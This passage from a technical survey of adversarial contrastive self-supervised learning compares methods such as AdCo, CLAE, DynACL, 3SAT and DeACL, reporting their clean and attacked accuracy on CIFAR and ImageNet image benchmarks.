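| Inferior positives | 87.6% | 41.5% | 82.4% | 52.3% |
| Hard negatives | 84.1% | 40.0% | 81.3% | 52.6% |
| Both | 85.7% | 43.0% | 83.2% | 52.7% |

The combined loss raised robust accuracy by 4 points in RoCL and 1.7 in AdvCL, and also raised standard accuracy in both. On CIFAR-100, the robust accuracy gains were 4.1 and 1.1 points. But PGD doesn't measure either method's robustness reliably, so improvements of this size need to be confirmed with AutoAttack. After adversarial full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, AdvCL's gain shrank to 0.4 points.

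Yu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the hard-negative loss in AdvCL separately. Removing the correction for false negatives lowered robust accuracy from 53.0% to 51.6%. Removing the extra weighting instead lowered it to 50.0%, and lowered standard accuracy from 81.3% to 76.9%. Correcting for false negatives alone thus did worse than AdvCL's original loss, which suggests that false negatives are not the main limit on AdvCL's robustness. This is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' findings, because they removed particular images that looked like false negatives, whereas Yu and colleagues subtracted an average estimate.

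### Invariance, negatives or class-like targets

The robustness of these methods could come from matching clean and perturbed views, from separating different images, or from using targets that resemble classes. The best evidence for matching comes from CoreACL, a stripped-down method that Yu and colleagues built for their ablations. It matches two clean views and a perturbed whole image, without pseudo-labels or a high-frequency view. CoreACL reached 50.3% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 51.0% for AdvCL, in about half the training time per epoch. AdvCL's additions raised standard accuracy more, from 78.9% to 81.4%.

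CoreACL still uses negatives, so it can't show whether they contribute to robustness or only prevent collapse. DeACL allows a more direct test because its student learns to match a teacher's fixed features and so has little risk of collapsing. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* reports that adding negatives to the student's loss reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.3% to 34.2% and standard accuracy from 80.2% to 72.2%. BYORL also trains on adversarial examples without negatives. Negatives therefore seem to be one way to keep images apart during training rather than a source of robustness in themselves. The hard-negative results show that weighting still matters in methods that rely on negatives.

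Estimates of the benefit from class-like targets vary widely. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, pseudo-labels added 0.1 to 1.6 points of accuracy under PGD. Luo and colleagues took a finished ACL encoder and trained it briefly on pseudo-labels from its own clusters, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.6% to 43.2% and lowered standard accuracy by 1.9 points. ACL had more room to improve because it perturbs heavily altered crops rather than whole images. The extra stage also switched to the TRADES loss, so the pseudo-labels may not account for the whole gain.

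Pseudo-labels helped more with few clusters than with many. With clusters from the ImageNet encoder, Fan and colleagues measured 50.1% robust accuracy for 2 or 10 clusters, 49.3% for 50 and 49.0% for 500, almost the same as with no pseudo-labels. More clusters mean fewer images in each, which brings the task closer to telling individual images apart, and the contrastive loss already trains the encoder to do that. Two clusters worked as well as ten, so the clusters apparently have to be broad but don't have to match the real classes.

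## Adversarial views and hard negatives that aim at better features

Some methods with "adversarial" in their names make the pretraining task harder to help the encoder learn better features, not to resist attacks. Their developers judge them by accuracy on clean images. Qi and Shah call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial pretraining is only about robustness.

Most methods in both groups solve a min-max problem, but they differ in what the adversary may change, how large the change may be, and which test is used to measure success.

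| Kind of method | What the adversary changes | Limit | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust pretraining | Pixels | Small change to each value, such as 8/255 | Accuracy under attack |
| Harder views | Pixels | Small change to each value | Clean accuracy |
| Learned negatives | Stored feature vectors | Each vector has length one | Clean accuracy |
| Hard-negative sampling and mixing | The weight or content of negatives | No limit tied to pixels | Clean accuracy |
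| Learned views | Pixels | Total change over the image | Clean accuracy |
| Learned masks | Which parts of the image stay visible | Penalty for hiding everything or nothing | Clean accuracy |

The first two rows differ only in the test, which makes harder views the difficult case.

### Learning the negatives

A negative that is already far from the anchor teaches the encoder little. MoCo replaces only a few of its stored negatives at each step, so many of them are out of date. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *AdCo*, replaced this store with 65,536 vectors that training adjusts directly:

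$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|n_1\|=\dots=\|n_K\|=1}\ L_{\mathrm{con}}(\theta,\,n_1,\dots,n_K)$$

The encoder's weights θ move to lower the contrastive loss, and the negatives *n*ₖ move to raise it. For a batch of *N* anchors with features *q*ᵢ, the gradient for one negative is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{con}}}{\partial n_k}=\frac{1}{N\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(n_k\mid q_i)\,q_i$$

where *p*(*n*ₖ | *q*ᵢ) is the probability that the loss assigns to *n*ₖ as the match for anchor *i*. Each negative therefore moves towards the anchors it already resembles. If the probability is 0.30 for one anchor and 0.05 for another, the first pulls six times as hard.

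With a ResNet-50 and linear probing on ImageNet, AdCo reached 68.6% accuracy after 200 epochs, compared with 67.5% for MoCo v2. After 800 epochs the figures were 72.8% and 71.1%. AdCo needed only about 7% more GPU time per epoch, because updating the vectors doesn't require another pass through the network, whereas an attack on pixels requires at least one.

These vectors need not come from any real image, which is a problem for positives but not for negatives. Qi and Shah describe CaCo, a later method that also stores positives and moves them towards the anchor, making the task easier. When its developers moved the positives away instead, the features collapsed and accuracy fell almost to zero. A pixel attack avoids this problem because the perturbed image stays within ε of the original, so matching the two still makes sense.

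*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) also changes features rather than pixels. An encoder can often solve the contrastive task with a few easy features and discard the rest. The paper's method, implicit feature modification, makes those features less sufficient by shifting the positive *z*⁺ and every negative *z*⁻ relative to the anchor *z*:

$$z^+\leftarrow z^+-\varepsilon z,\qquad z^-\leftarrow z^-+\varepsilon z$$

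When *z* has length one, this lowers the positive's similarity by ε and raises each negative's by ε. In the earlier example, with similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, a shift of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.56. Here ε limits the change in the features and doesn't indicate how large a pixel change would have the same effect. Qi and Shah list a standard accuracy of 91.9% on CIFAR-10 for this method but don't list its robust accuracy.

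### Choosing and mixing hard negatives

Hard-negative sampling keeps the real images and gives more weight to those that resemble the anchor. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, replaced the plain average over negatives with a weighted one:

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,e^{s_k}}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=e^{\beta s_k}$$

where *s*ₖ is the negative's similarity to the anchor, with the temperature set to 1 for simplicity. At β = 0 all negatives have equal weight, and a higher β favours the hard ones. Like the loss from Yu and colleagues, the full loss also corrects for false negatives. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2022) instead uses labels to exclude them, which a label-free method can't do.

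*Revisiting Contrastive Learning through the Lens of Neighborhood Component Analysis* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two-part loss reached 56.8% standard accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 53.7% for SimCLR.

MoCHi creates new negatives by taking the stored negatives most similar to the anchor and mixing their features with one another and with the anchor's. Hu and colleagues list it at 68.0% on ImageNet after 200 epochs, half a point above MoCo v2. After 800 epochs they list it at 68.7%, 2.4 points below MoCo v2, so making the task harder evidently does not always improve the features.

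### Learned views and masks

SimCLR's crops and colour changes were chosen by trial and error. *Viewmaker Networks* (2020) replaces them with a second network that learns to produce the views while the encoder learns to match them. An ℓ1 limit caps the total change to an image so that the views stay recognizable. The method performed well on images, speech and wearable-sensor data, where good hand-made views are harder to find.

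An ℓ1 limit is a poor match for the usual ℓ∞ attack. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 distance of about 96. Within the same limit, a view generator could change 96 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. Combining learned views with hand-made ones improved robustness to common image corruptions, but this does not measure robustness to attack.

ADIOS, from Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning*, learns what to hide. A masking network *M* with weights φ gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the image is multiplied by the result:

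$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ d\big(f_\theta(x\odot M_\phi(x)),\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The encoder learns to give the masked and full images similar features, while the masking network learns to produce masks that make those features differ. Hiding the whole image would be an easy way to do this, so a penalty discourages masks that hide everything or nothing. The resulting masks tend to cover meaningful parts of the image, which forces the encoder to infer one part from the others.

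Qi and Shah list results for encoders pretrained on a subset of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, where adding ADIOS to SimCLR raised standard accuracy from 91.3% to 93.4%. Shi and colleagues also report better "robustness", but they measure it on the backgrounds challenge, which tests how much a classifier relies on the scene behind an object, not how it handles small perturbations.

### CLAE, the borderline case

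CLAE, introduced in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2020), looks much more like robust pretraining because it perturbs the pixels of a view to raise the contrastive loss, much as the instance-wise attack in RoCL does. But its stated goal is a better representation rather than resistance to attack.

Their attack treats a batch as a classification problem in which each image is its own class. The perturbed copies act as the class weights, and the attacker chooses all the perturbations together:

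$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_B}\ \sum_{i=1}^{B}-\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot f(x_i+\delta_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot f(x_k+\delta_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a view of image *i* and *B* is the batch size. Each perturbed copy is the positive for its own view and a negative for every other view, so one perturbation can make both kinds of pair harder. Training adds this loss, computed on the perturbed copies, to the ordinary contrastive loss.

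CLAE takes a single gradient step from the unperturbed view, where the view and its copy are identical. If features have length one, as in SimCLR, the similarity between the two is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero and only the negatives determine the direction of the step. CLAE's attack is thus closer to pushing images towards one another than to pushing an image away from itself.

The paper gives the perturbation limit as an ℓ2 norm, but the attack changes every pixel value by ε, so the limit is actually ℓ∞. The best setting was ε = 0.03, which is almost the same as the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

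With SimCLR and a ResNet-18, CLAE raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 53.8% to 55.5%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.3% with and without CLAE. Ho and Vasconcelos also pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the frozen encoder on eight other datasets. CLAE beat SimCLR on seven and tied on the eighth, although most of the gains were between 0.3 and 1.7 points.

In *Self-supervised Pre-training with Hard Examples Improves Visual Representations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) did something similar on full ImageNet. Their method, HEXA, perturbs one of MoCo v2's two views with a single step. It raised standard accuracy from 67.5% to 68.9% after 200 epochs, but only from 71.1% to 71.7% after 800. They suggest that training on hard examples covers the space of possible views faster, an advantage that shrinks when ordinary training has longer to cover it.

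RoCL, by contrast, lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost eight points with perturbations of about the same size. CLAE may avoid this loss partly because it takes one attack step, while RoCL takes seven. Stronger attacks usually help in robust training, but when Ho and Vasconcelos tried PGD in CLAE, accuracy was slightly lower than with one step, though still above SimCLR's.

CLAE and HEXA also normalize clean and perturbed images separately, which lets the clean path specialize in clean images. Someone who wants high standard accuracy would naturally use that path. ACL also separates the two, and its frozen encoder lost nearly all its robustness when it used the clean normalization parameters. An encoder trained on adversarial examples can therefore have almost no robustness in the form people use.

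The literature sometimes groups these methods with those developed to resist attacks. Qi and Shah do this with CLAE, and list a CIFAR-10 result of 76.7% under "robust linear" evaluation. In the CLAE paper, that number is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on clean images.

Ho and Vasconcelos report that their adversarial examples reduced a downstream classifier's accuracy by only 20%, but they made those examples with one step against the contrastive loss, not by attacking the classifier. They attribute the small drop to a weak attack. The other images in the batch serve as the class weights and change from batch to batch, so the best direction for a perturbation is uncertain.

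### How much robustness these methods reach

Ko and colleagues ran the most useful test because they attacked the finished classifier. They pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-100, trained linear classifiers on the frozen features, and used a one-step attack with a radius of 0.002 (about 0.5/255). They also tested the encoders on CIFAR-10.

| Pretraining loss | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
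|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 53.7% | 25.2% | 76.3% | 43.5% |
| Hard negatives, corrected for false ones | 56.8% | 31.0% | 77.2% | 48.4% |
| Same, plus perturbed views | 56.2% | 40.1% | 76.4% | 59.3% |

Hard negatives alone raised accuracy under attack proportionally more than they raised clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 47% of clean accuracy for SimCLR and 55% with hard negatives. Adding perturbed views had a larger effect, raising the share to 71%.

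The perturbed views in the last row are the kind CLAE uses, with extra weight on images that are difficult for the encoder. The gain did not depend on the weighting. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 27.3% with hard negatives alone, 31.2% with weighted perturbed views and 31.6% with unweighted ones.

Ko and colleagues show CLAE's result only in a plot. They state that their final method, which reached 41.0% on CIFAR-100, was 4 to 16 points ahead of earlier methods. CLAE was the strongest of these, so it must have scored about 37%. Its perturbations therefore produce some robustness, although CLAE was not designed for that.

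This robustness was measured at a very small radius, about one sixteenth of 8/255. Even SimCLR classified 43.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly at this radius, whereas Kim and colleagues measured only 0.6% at 8/255. The attack was also weak, since PGD at the same radius lowered the hard-negative encoder's accuracy from 31.0% to 28.8%, and AutoAttack might lower it further.

Higher standard accuracy does not always come with greater robustness in these experiments either. Ko and colleagues gave SimCLR an additional positive made by blending a view with another image. An even blend raised standard accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 1.5 points. A blend with 90% of the original view raised standard accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy under attack by 5.8 points.

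### Why harder training gives no guarantee

Robust accuracy depends on the features *f*(*x* + δ) for every permitted perturbation δ of a test image. AdCo's loss contains only the features of ordinary views and the learned vectors, not the features of these perturbed images. Two encoders that agree on every training view therefore have the same loss, even if one changes sharply a tiny distance away from those views. Random crops and colour changes rarely solve this problem.

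Learned masks leave a similar gap. A mask multiplies each pixel value by a number between 0 and 1, so it can only darken pixels, while an attacker can also brighten them. ADIOS also trains on images with large missing regions, so its encoder may learn to infer a dog's head from the body and still fail to recognize a complete dog after pixel values change by at most 8/255.

Hard negatives can still help by moving classes apart. Robinson and colleagues show that, in a limiting case, their sampling method groups each class into a tight cluster and places the clusters as far apart as possible. Features then have to move further before the classifier's prediction changes. But the effect may be too small to matter at the usual perturbation radius of 8/255. Suppose an attack moves the features by 0.1 for every 1/255 of perturbation, and hard negatives increase the distance to the decision boundary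 from 0.10 to 0.15. The image now withstands a radius of 1.5/255 instead of 1/255, but at 8/255 the features move by 0.8 and the attack still succeeds. If the harder task also makes the features more sensitive to pixel changes, even this small gain may disappear.

Hard-negative sampling also risks pushing the wrong images apart. Gupta and colleagues made encoders more robust by dropping negatives that were too similar to the anchor, which are the ones this sampling favours. Their result is compatible with that of Ko and colleagues if most of the harm comes from false negatives, since the loss Ko and colleagues tested includes a correction for them.

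Harder negatives are more likely to help at larger radii when the encoder also trains on bounded perturbations, which limit how far the features move. Yu and colleagues tested this combination by adding hard-negative weights to AdvCL. On CIFAR-100 with linear probing, accuracy under 200-step PGD rose from 27.1% to 29.6%. Their loss also weakened the pull of perturbed copies on clean images, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

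## How strong data augmentation conflicts with robustness

Early robust methods such as RoCL and ACL copied SimCLR's heavy cropping and colour changes. Luo and colleagues argue that these augmentations explain much of ACL's weakness under attack. Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation to learn useful features, but it makes adversarial training less effective.

### The argument and its evidence

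The contrastive loss only pulls together views of the same image, but strong augmentation lets the resulting features group images by class. A tight crop of one dog may show little except brown fur, and so may a tight crop of another dog. Training pulls each dog's other views towards its fur crop, so the features of the two dogs move together. Mild augmentation rarely creates such overlaps, and Luo and colleagues found that it severely reduced SimCLR's standard accuracy. Their result supports the need for strong augmentation, but the overlap explanation comes from earlier theoretical work.

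Strong augmentation also makes the training images less similar to the test images, which stay uncropped and keep their colours. In the settings that Luo and colleagues examined, a crop can cover as little as 10% of a CIFAR-10 image, or about 10 by 10 pixels, which the augmentation then enlarges to 32 by 32. They measured the gap between training and test images with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two datasets that is zero when their distributions match. With strong augmentation, the gap was about six times as large as with the flips and small shifts that supervised adversarial training normally uses.

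This gap matters because adversarial training enforces stability only within a distance ε of the training images. An encoder can be stable around enlarged patches of fur and still be fragile around whole dogs. Luo and colleagues support this argument with a theorem that gives an upper bound on the loss on test images, which grows with the distance between the augmented and original images. When that distance is very large, the theorem no longer guarantees good test performance. Luo and colleagues conclude that it guarantees poor performance, which an upper bound can't show.

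Experiments give better evidence that strong augmentation conflicts with robustness. Strong augmentation also harmed supervised adversarial training, so the problem isn't specific to contrastive losses. AdvCL improved when it perturbed whole images instead of crops, which also suggests a conflict.

Luo and colleagues add that strong augmentation can make images of different classes nearly identical. If two images differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can make them identical, and no encoder can then tell them apart. With mild augmentation, CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are always farther apart than this. When Luo and colleagues applied ACL's augmentation 50 times to each training image, the smallest distance between classes was close to zero. One likely cause is that some photographs contain solid black or white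 areas, which look the same after a tight crop. But the smallest distance depends only on the closest pair, so it doesn't show how often images of different classes become this similar or how much this harms training.

### The best fixed strength

Luo and colleagues control the strength of the augmentation with a single number *s*. At *s* = 0 the only augmentation is a random horizontal flip, and at *s* = 1 the augmentation is as strong as ACL's. The settings vary linearly with *s*. For example, the smallest allowed crop covers a fraction 1 − 0.9*s* of the image.

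They then trained ACL at different fixed strengths. The best compromise was about *s* = 0.5, which reached 41.79% robust accuracy, compared with 37.62% at full strength. This closed roughly half of the gap to the supervised baseline, which reached 46.23%. Lowering *s* also reduced standard accuracy, as expected from the argument.

### DynACL: from strong to weak augmentation

DynACL (dynamic adversarial contrastive learning) changes the strength during training instead of looking for a single best value. Strong augmentation at the start helps the encoder learn features that group images by class. Milder augmentation later makes the training images more like the test images, so that robustness carries over. For a run of *T* epochs, the strength at epoch *t* is

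$$s(t)=1-\left\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\right\rfloor\frac{K}{T}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and *K* is the number of epochs between changes. With *T* = 1,000 and *K* = 50, the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs.

DynACL keeps ACL's separate contrastive losses for clean and perturbed views, but gradually shifts weight from the clean loss to the adversarial one:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-w)\,L_{\mathrm{clean}}+(1+w)\,L_{\mathrm{adv}},\qquad w=\lambda\,(1-s(t))$$

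The default λ is 2/3. At epoch 500, *s* is 0.5 and *w* is 1/3, which gives the settings in the middle row:

| Epoch | Strength *s* | Smallest crop | Chance of colour change | Clean weight | Adversarial weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 55% | 40% | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 950 | 0.05 | 95.5% | 4% | 0.37 | 1.63 |

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and standard linear probing, DynACL reached 45.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, 7.4 points more than ACL, but its standard accuracy was 1.9 points lower, at 77.41%. DynACL also borrows two techniques from BYOL: keeping a slow-moving copy of the encoder and blocking gradients through that copy. Without them, robust accuracy was still 44.92%, but standard accuracy dropped to 75.76%. They therefore explain almost none of the gain in robustness and mainly help standard accuracy.

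The schedule adds almost no computation. Training DynACL took 29.4 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 32.7 hours for ACL and 105 for AdvCL.

DynACL's advantage over ACL mostly disappeared after adversarial full fine-tuning, with robust accuracy at 50.54% for DynACL and 49.46% for ACL. The schedule therefore matters mainly for using the encoder without retraining it.

### DynACL++: adding pseudo-labels

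DynACL++ adds a short stage to reduce the mismatch between recognizing individual images and recognizing classes:

1. Compute features for all training images with the clean set of normalization parameters.
2. Group the features with k-means clustering and use each image's cluster as its pseudo-label.
3. Switch to the adversarial normalization parameters, freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on the pseudo-labels for 10 epochs.
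4. Train the whole network on the pseudo-labels for 25 epochs with the TRADES loss.

The linear classifier is trained first because fine-tuning from a random classifier can distort features the encoder has learned. This extra stage takes about an hour.

Luo and colleagues tested the schedule and the pseudo-label stage separately on CIFAR-10:

| Schedule | Pseudo-label stage | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack |
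|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 79.32% | 37.62% |
| No | Yes | 77.40% | 43.24% |
| Yes | No | 77.41% | 45.04% |
| Yes | Yes | 79.81% | 46.46% |

Pseudo-labels added 5.6 points to ACL but only 1.4 points to DynACL. They can therefore make an encoder more robust, but most of their benefit disappears when DynACL's augmentation schedule is already in place. One possible reason is that the pseudo-label stage, like DynACL's schedule, ends training on images that resemble the test images. The published algorithm lists no strong augmentation for this stage. Testing the stage with strong augmentation would help separate the effect of the pseudo-labels from that of weaker augmentation.

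The "schedule" in this table also includes the changing loss weights. When Luo and colleagues kept the weights equal in DynACL++, robust accuracy was 44.81%, 1.6 points above ACL with pseudo-labels. The changing weights add another 1.7 points. So when a pseudo-label stage follows, the augmentation schedule contributes less than the 7.4-point gain over ACL suggests.

The exact shape of the schedule makes little difference. Changing the strength every epoch or every 100 epochs instead of every 50 lowered robust accuracy by about 0.7 points. Stopping the decline at *s* = 0.3 lowered it by 0.6 points.

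The results on other datasets were less uniform. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 15.68% for ACL to 19.25% for DynACL and 20.05% for DynACL++. On STL-10, DynACL reached 46.59%, far above ACL's 33.24% but only slightly above the 45.26% that AdvCL had reached without an augmentation schedule.

### Training for longer

Supervised adversarial training often suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, a supervised network began to overfit after about 100 epochs and eventually lost 12% of robust accuracy, while DynACL's robust accuracy kept rising, even in a 2,000-epoch run.

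The schedule is probably not the only reason, because ACL's robust accuracy also rose throughout its normal training run. If the schedule stretches with the length of the run, as its formula implies, *s* is at or below 0.1 for only the last 200 epochs of the 2,000-epoch test. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if the encoder trained for much longer on almost unaltered images.

*ASTrA* (Chhipa, Vashishtha et al., 2025) reports that ACL overfits over 2,000 epochs, but its figures show a loss of standard accuracy rather than robustness. After adversarial full fine-tuning, the longer run had 76.3% standard accuracy, compared with 82.2% for ACL's usual training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.6% for the longer run and 49.3% for the usual training.

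Even without this decline, an encoder can be much more robust on its training images than on new ones. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Tang and Cao, 2024) reports this gap for a ResNet-34 trained with the teacher-based method DeACL. Robust accuracy was 75.6% on training images and 56.6% on test images for CIFAR-10, and 53.0% on training images and 30.7% on test images for CIFAR-100.

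*Overfitting In Contrastive Learning?* (2024) found that ordinary contrastive learning can also overfit if training lasts long enough, making the encoder worse at bringing positive pairs together. By contrast, Çağatan and colleagues found that longer training maintained or slightly improved the robustness of ordinary self-supervised encoders. Neither result covers adversarial pretraining, but together they suggest that the absence of overfitting at 2,000 epochs may not hold for every dataset and training length.

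### Attacking only the original images

DynACL reduces augmentation gradually, but a trainer can also keep it out of the adversarial loss from the start. In 2025, Fang, He and colleagues, in *3SAT*, used ordinary BYOL training on two augmented views, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and added a separate loss on the original image *x*:

$$\mathcal{L}=L_{\mathrm{BYOL}}(x_1,x_2)+a(t)\,d(x,\,x+\delta),\qquad a(t)=\max\Big(0,\frac{t-W}{T-W}\Big)$$

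Here *d* is the distance between the features of the original and perturbed images, and *W* is the number of epochs before adversarial training begins. With *W* = 200 and *T* = 1,000, the weight *a* is zero until epoch 200 and reaches 0.5 at epoch 600. Training collapsed with a constant weight, so the gradual start is necessary. Because *x* and *x* + δ look almost the same, an untrained encoder can match them without learning anything useful.

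3SAT attacks one image per training example, whereas ACL attacks two views, and its training time was 14.3 hours, about half of DynACL's. It also had the best results with a frozen ResNet-18 and standard linear probing:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 79.3% | 37.6% | 45.3% | 15.7% |
| DynACL | 77.4% | 45.0% | 45.7% | 19.3% |
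| ASTrA | 80.5% | 46.4% | 53.2% | 21.3% |
| 3SAT | 89.1% | 49.7% | 57.9% | 28.0% |

These results fit the argument about augmentation but don't isolate its effect, because 3SAT also replaces ACL's contrastive loss with BYOL's and uses a single set of normalization parameters for clean and perturbed images. When Fang and colleagues gave 3SAT a separate set for each, robust accuracy was only 38.4% with the adversarial set, close to ACL's result. Attacking unaltered images is therefore not enough. Separate normalization made 3SAT less robust, although it was essential for ACL. ACL may need it more because its perturbed views are heavily augmented.

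Fang and colleagues report 66.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial full fine-tuning. The other label-free methods they list reach 45% to 51% under AutoAttack after full fine-tuning. Different encoders usually score similarly after this stage, so a lead of about 16 points needs independent confirmation.

### Keeping strong augmentation

Zhang and colleagues dispute the claim that strong augmentation has to harm robustness. Their method, DAQ-SDP, builds on DeACL's teacher-student setup. The student trains on mildly and strongly augmented images, both clean and perturbed, with separate normalization parameters for each of the four combinations. After training, DAQ-SDP keeps only the normalization parameters for mildly augmented, perturbed images. Strong augmentation therefore helps train the shared filters, while the final normalization suits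 images closer to the test images.

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, adding strongly augmented images raised accuracy under PGD from 30.7% to 31.6% with shared normalization and to 32.1% with separate normalization. The full DAQ-SDP method, which also perturbs the network's weights late in training, reached 33.1%. Under AutoAttack, it improved on the DeACL baseline by 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-10.

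With the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.1%, below the baseline's 45.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to fit the more varied images. Most evidence for the dilemma comes from ResNet-18, so the dilemma may be weaker in larger networks. The teacher may also matter, because its features give the student a fixed target for strongly altered images. Addepalli and colleagues use a related compromise, with weak augmentation for the teacher and strong for the student.

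ASTrA changes the attack instead of the augmentation. A second network sets the attack's radius, step size and number of steps for each image, and learns from how much the perturbation raises the contrastive loss. ASTrA also adds a loss that matches clean and perturbed views. It otherwise follows ACL, apparently including ACL's strong augmentation, yet its frozen encoder was slightly more robust than DynACL's. Strong augmentation therefore doesn't seem to rule out this level of robustness.

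The two approaches can also work together. Adding ASTrA's attacks to DynACL raised accuracy under AutoAttack after full fine-tuning from 50.5% to 51.9%.

ICLR Blogposts describes adversarial invariant regularization (AIR), which keeps DynACL's schedule and adds a penalty based on comparing augmented views with the original images. AIR uses the encoder's similarities to compute the probability that each augmented view matches each original image in the batch. It then penalizes differences between the probabilities for two views of the same image, so that cropping or recolouring affects the features less. Chhipa and colleagues list a gain over DynACL of 1.2 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, but only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10.

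### Larger images

Strong crops may do less damage to larger photographs, though the available experiments hardly test this. A crop that covers 10% of a 224-by-224 image still contains about 71 by 71 pixels, enough to show a recognizable part of an object.

Chhipa and colleagues tested ACL and ASTrA on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. After adversarial full fine-tuning, ACL had 19.2% standard accuracy and 9.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ASTrA had 23.0% and 11.2%. The paper does not report results for DynACL, and at such low accuracy, a comparison with it would reveal little about augmentation.

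Training time is one obstacle. Running ACL on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images would take about 650 hours on RTX A5000 graphics cards, according to an estimate in ICLR Blogposts. *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shortens training by using a small subset of the images. The method repeatedly selects the batch whose training update should do most to keep features stable under attack on a separate validation set. It made ACL and DynACL about four times faster on CIFAR-10 without greatly reducing the robustness that carried over to other datasets.

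Xu and colleagues also used this method for the first ACL run on ImageNet. The published example trains on 5% of the images and tests the encoder on CIFAR-10. Its code is in a folder called "ImageNet_32", which suggests they shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels. If so, the run used many more kinds of objects than CIFAR-10, but the crops were just as small.

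## Learning features first and robustness second

DynACL moves from strong to weak augmentation within a single training run, whereas DeACL (decoupled adversarial contrastive learning) uses two runs. The first is an ordinary self-supervised run that produces an encoder with useful features but no robustness. The second is an adversarial run that trains another encoder to reproduce those features while resisting attack. This is a form of distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's outputs.

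### How DeACL works

In stage one, SimCLR trains the teacher *f*_T for 1,000 epochs without any attacks. In stage two, the frozen teacher's features serve as targets, and the student *f*_S trains for 100 epochs to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathrm{sim}\big(f_S(x),f_T(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_S(x+\delta),f_S(x)\big)$$

where λ is 2. The matching term rewards the student for giving a clean image the same features as the teacher does. The smoothness term rewards it for keeping those features when the image is perturbed. TRADES has the same structure, with a label in place of the teacher's features. Five PGD steps of DeACL's attack, described earlier, find δ.

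The student normally starts from the teacher's weights, but this is not essential. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* reports 45.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with the teacher's weights and 44.6% with random ones, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard linear probing. Stage two works best with the usual settings of supervised adversarial training. Using SimCLR's strong augmentation in this stage reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 6.9%, and adding a projection head reduced it to 42.5%.

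Training in two stages also saves time. Suppose self-supervised learning needs *M* times as many epochs as supervised learning, and adversarial training makes each epoch *N* times as long. Doing both at once takes about *M* × *N* times as long as ordinary supervised training, while doing them in turn takes about *M* + *N* times as long. If *M* is 10 and *N* is 7, that is 70 times as long compared with 17. In practice, DeACL took 0.45 GPU-days, compared with 2.65 for ACL and 12.6 for AdvCL. Addepalli and colleagues counted 1,700 forward and backward passes over the training set for DeACL, including the teacher, and 12,000 for both ACL and DynACL. DynACL's robust accuracy is almost the same as DeACL's.

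### Larger networks gain little from DeACL

Supervised adversarial training usually benefits from a larger network. Addepalli and colleagues found that DeACL barely does, and developed ProFeAT (projected feature adversarial training) to correct this. These are their CIFAR-100 results with standard linear probing:

| Network | Parameters | DeACL, clean | DeACL, AutoAttack | ProFeAT, clean | ProFeAT, AutoAttack |
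|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 51.5% | 21.9% | 53.5% | 22.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 24 million | 53.3% | 23.0% | 59.3% | 25.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 52.9% | 23.8% | 61.1% | 26.8% |

Their explanation is that SimCLR trains the teacher to tell individual images apart, so details that identify an image dominate the teacher's final features, and details that separate classes have less weight. Matching these features by cosine similarity rewards the student mainly for copying the dominant details, so it learns the class information less well. A larger network can fit the teacher's task more closely, which makes the problem worse.

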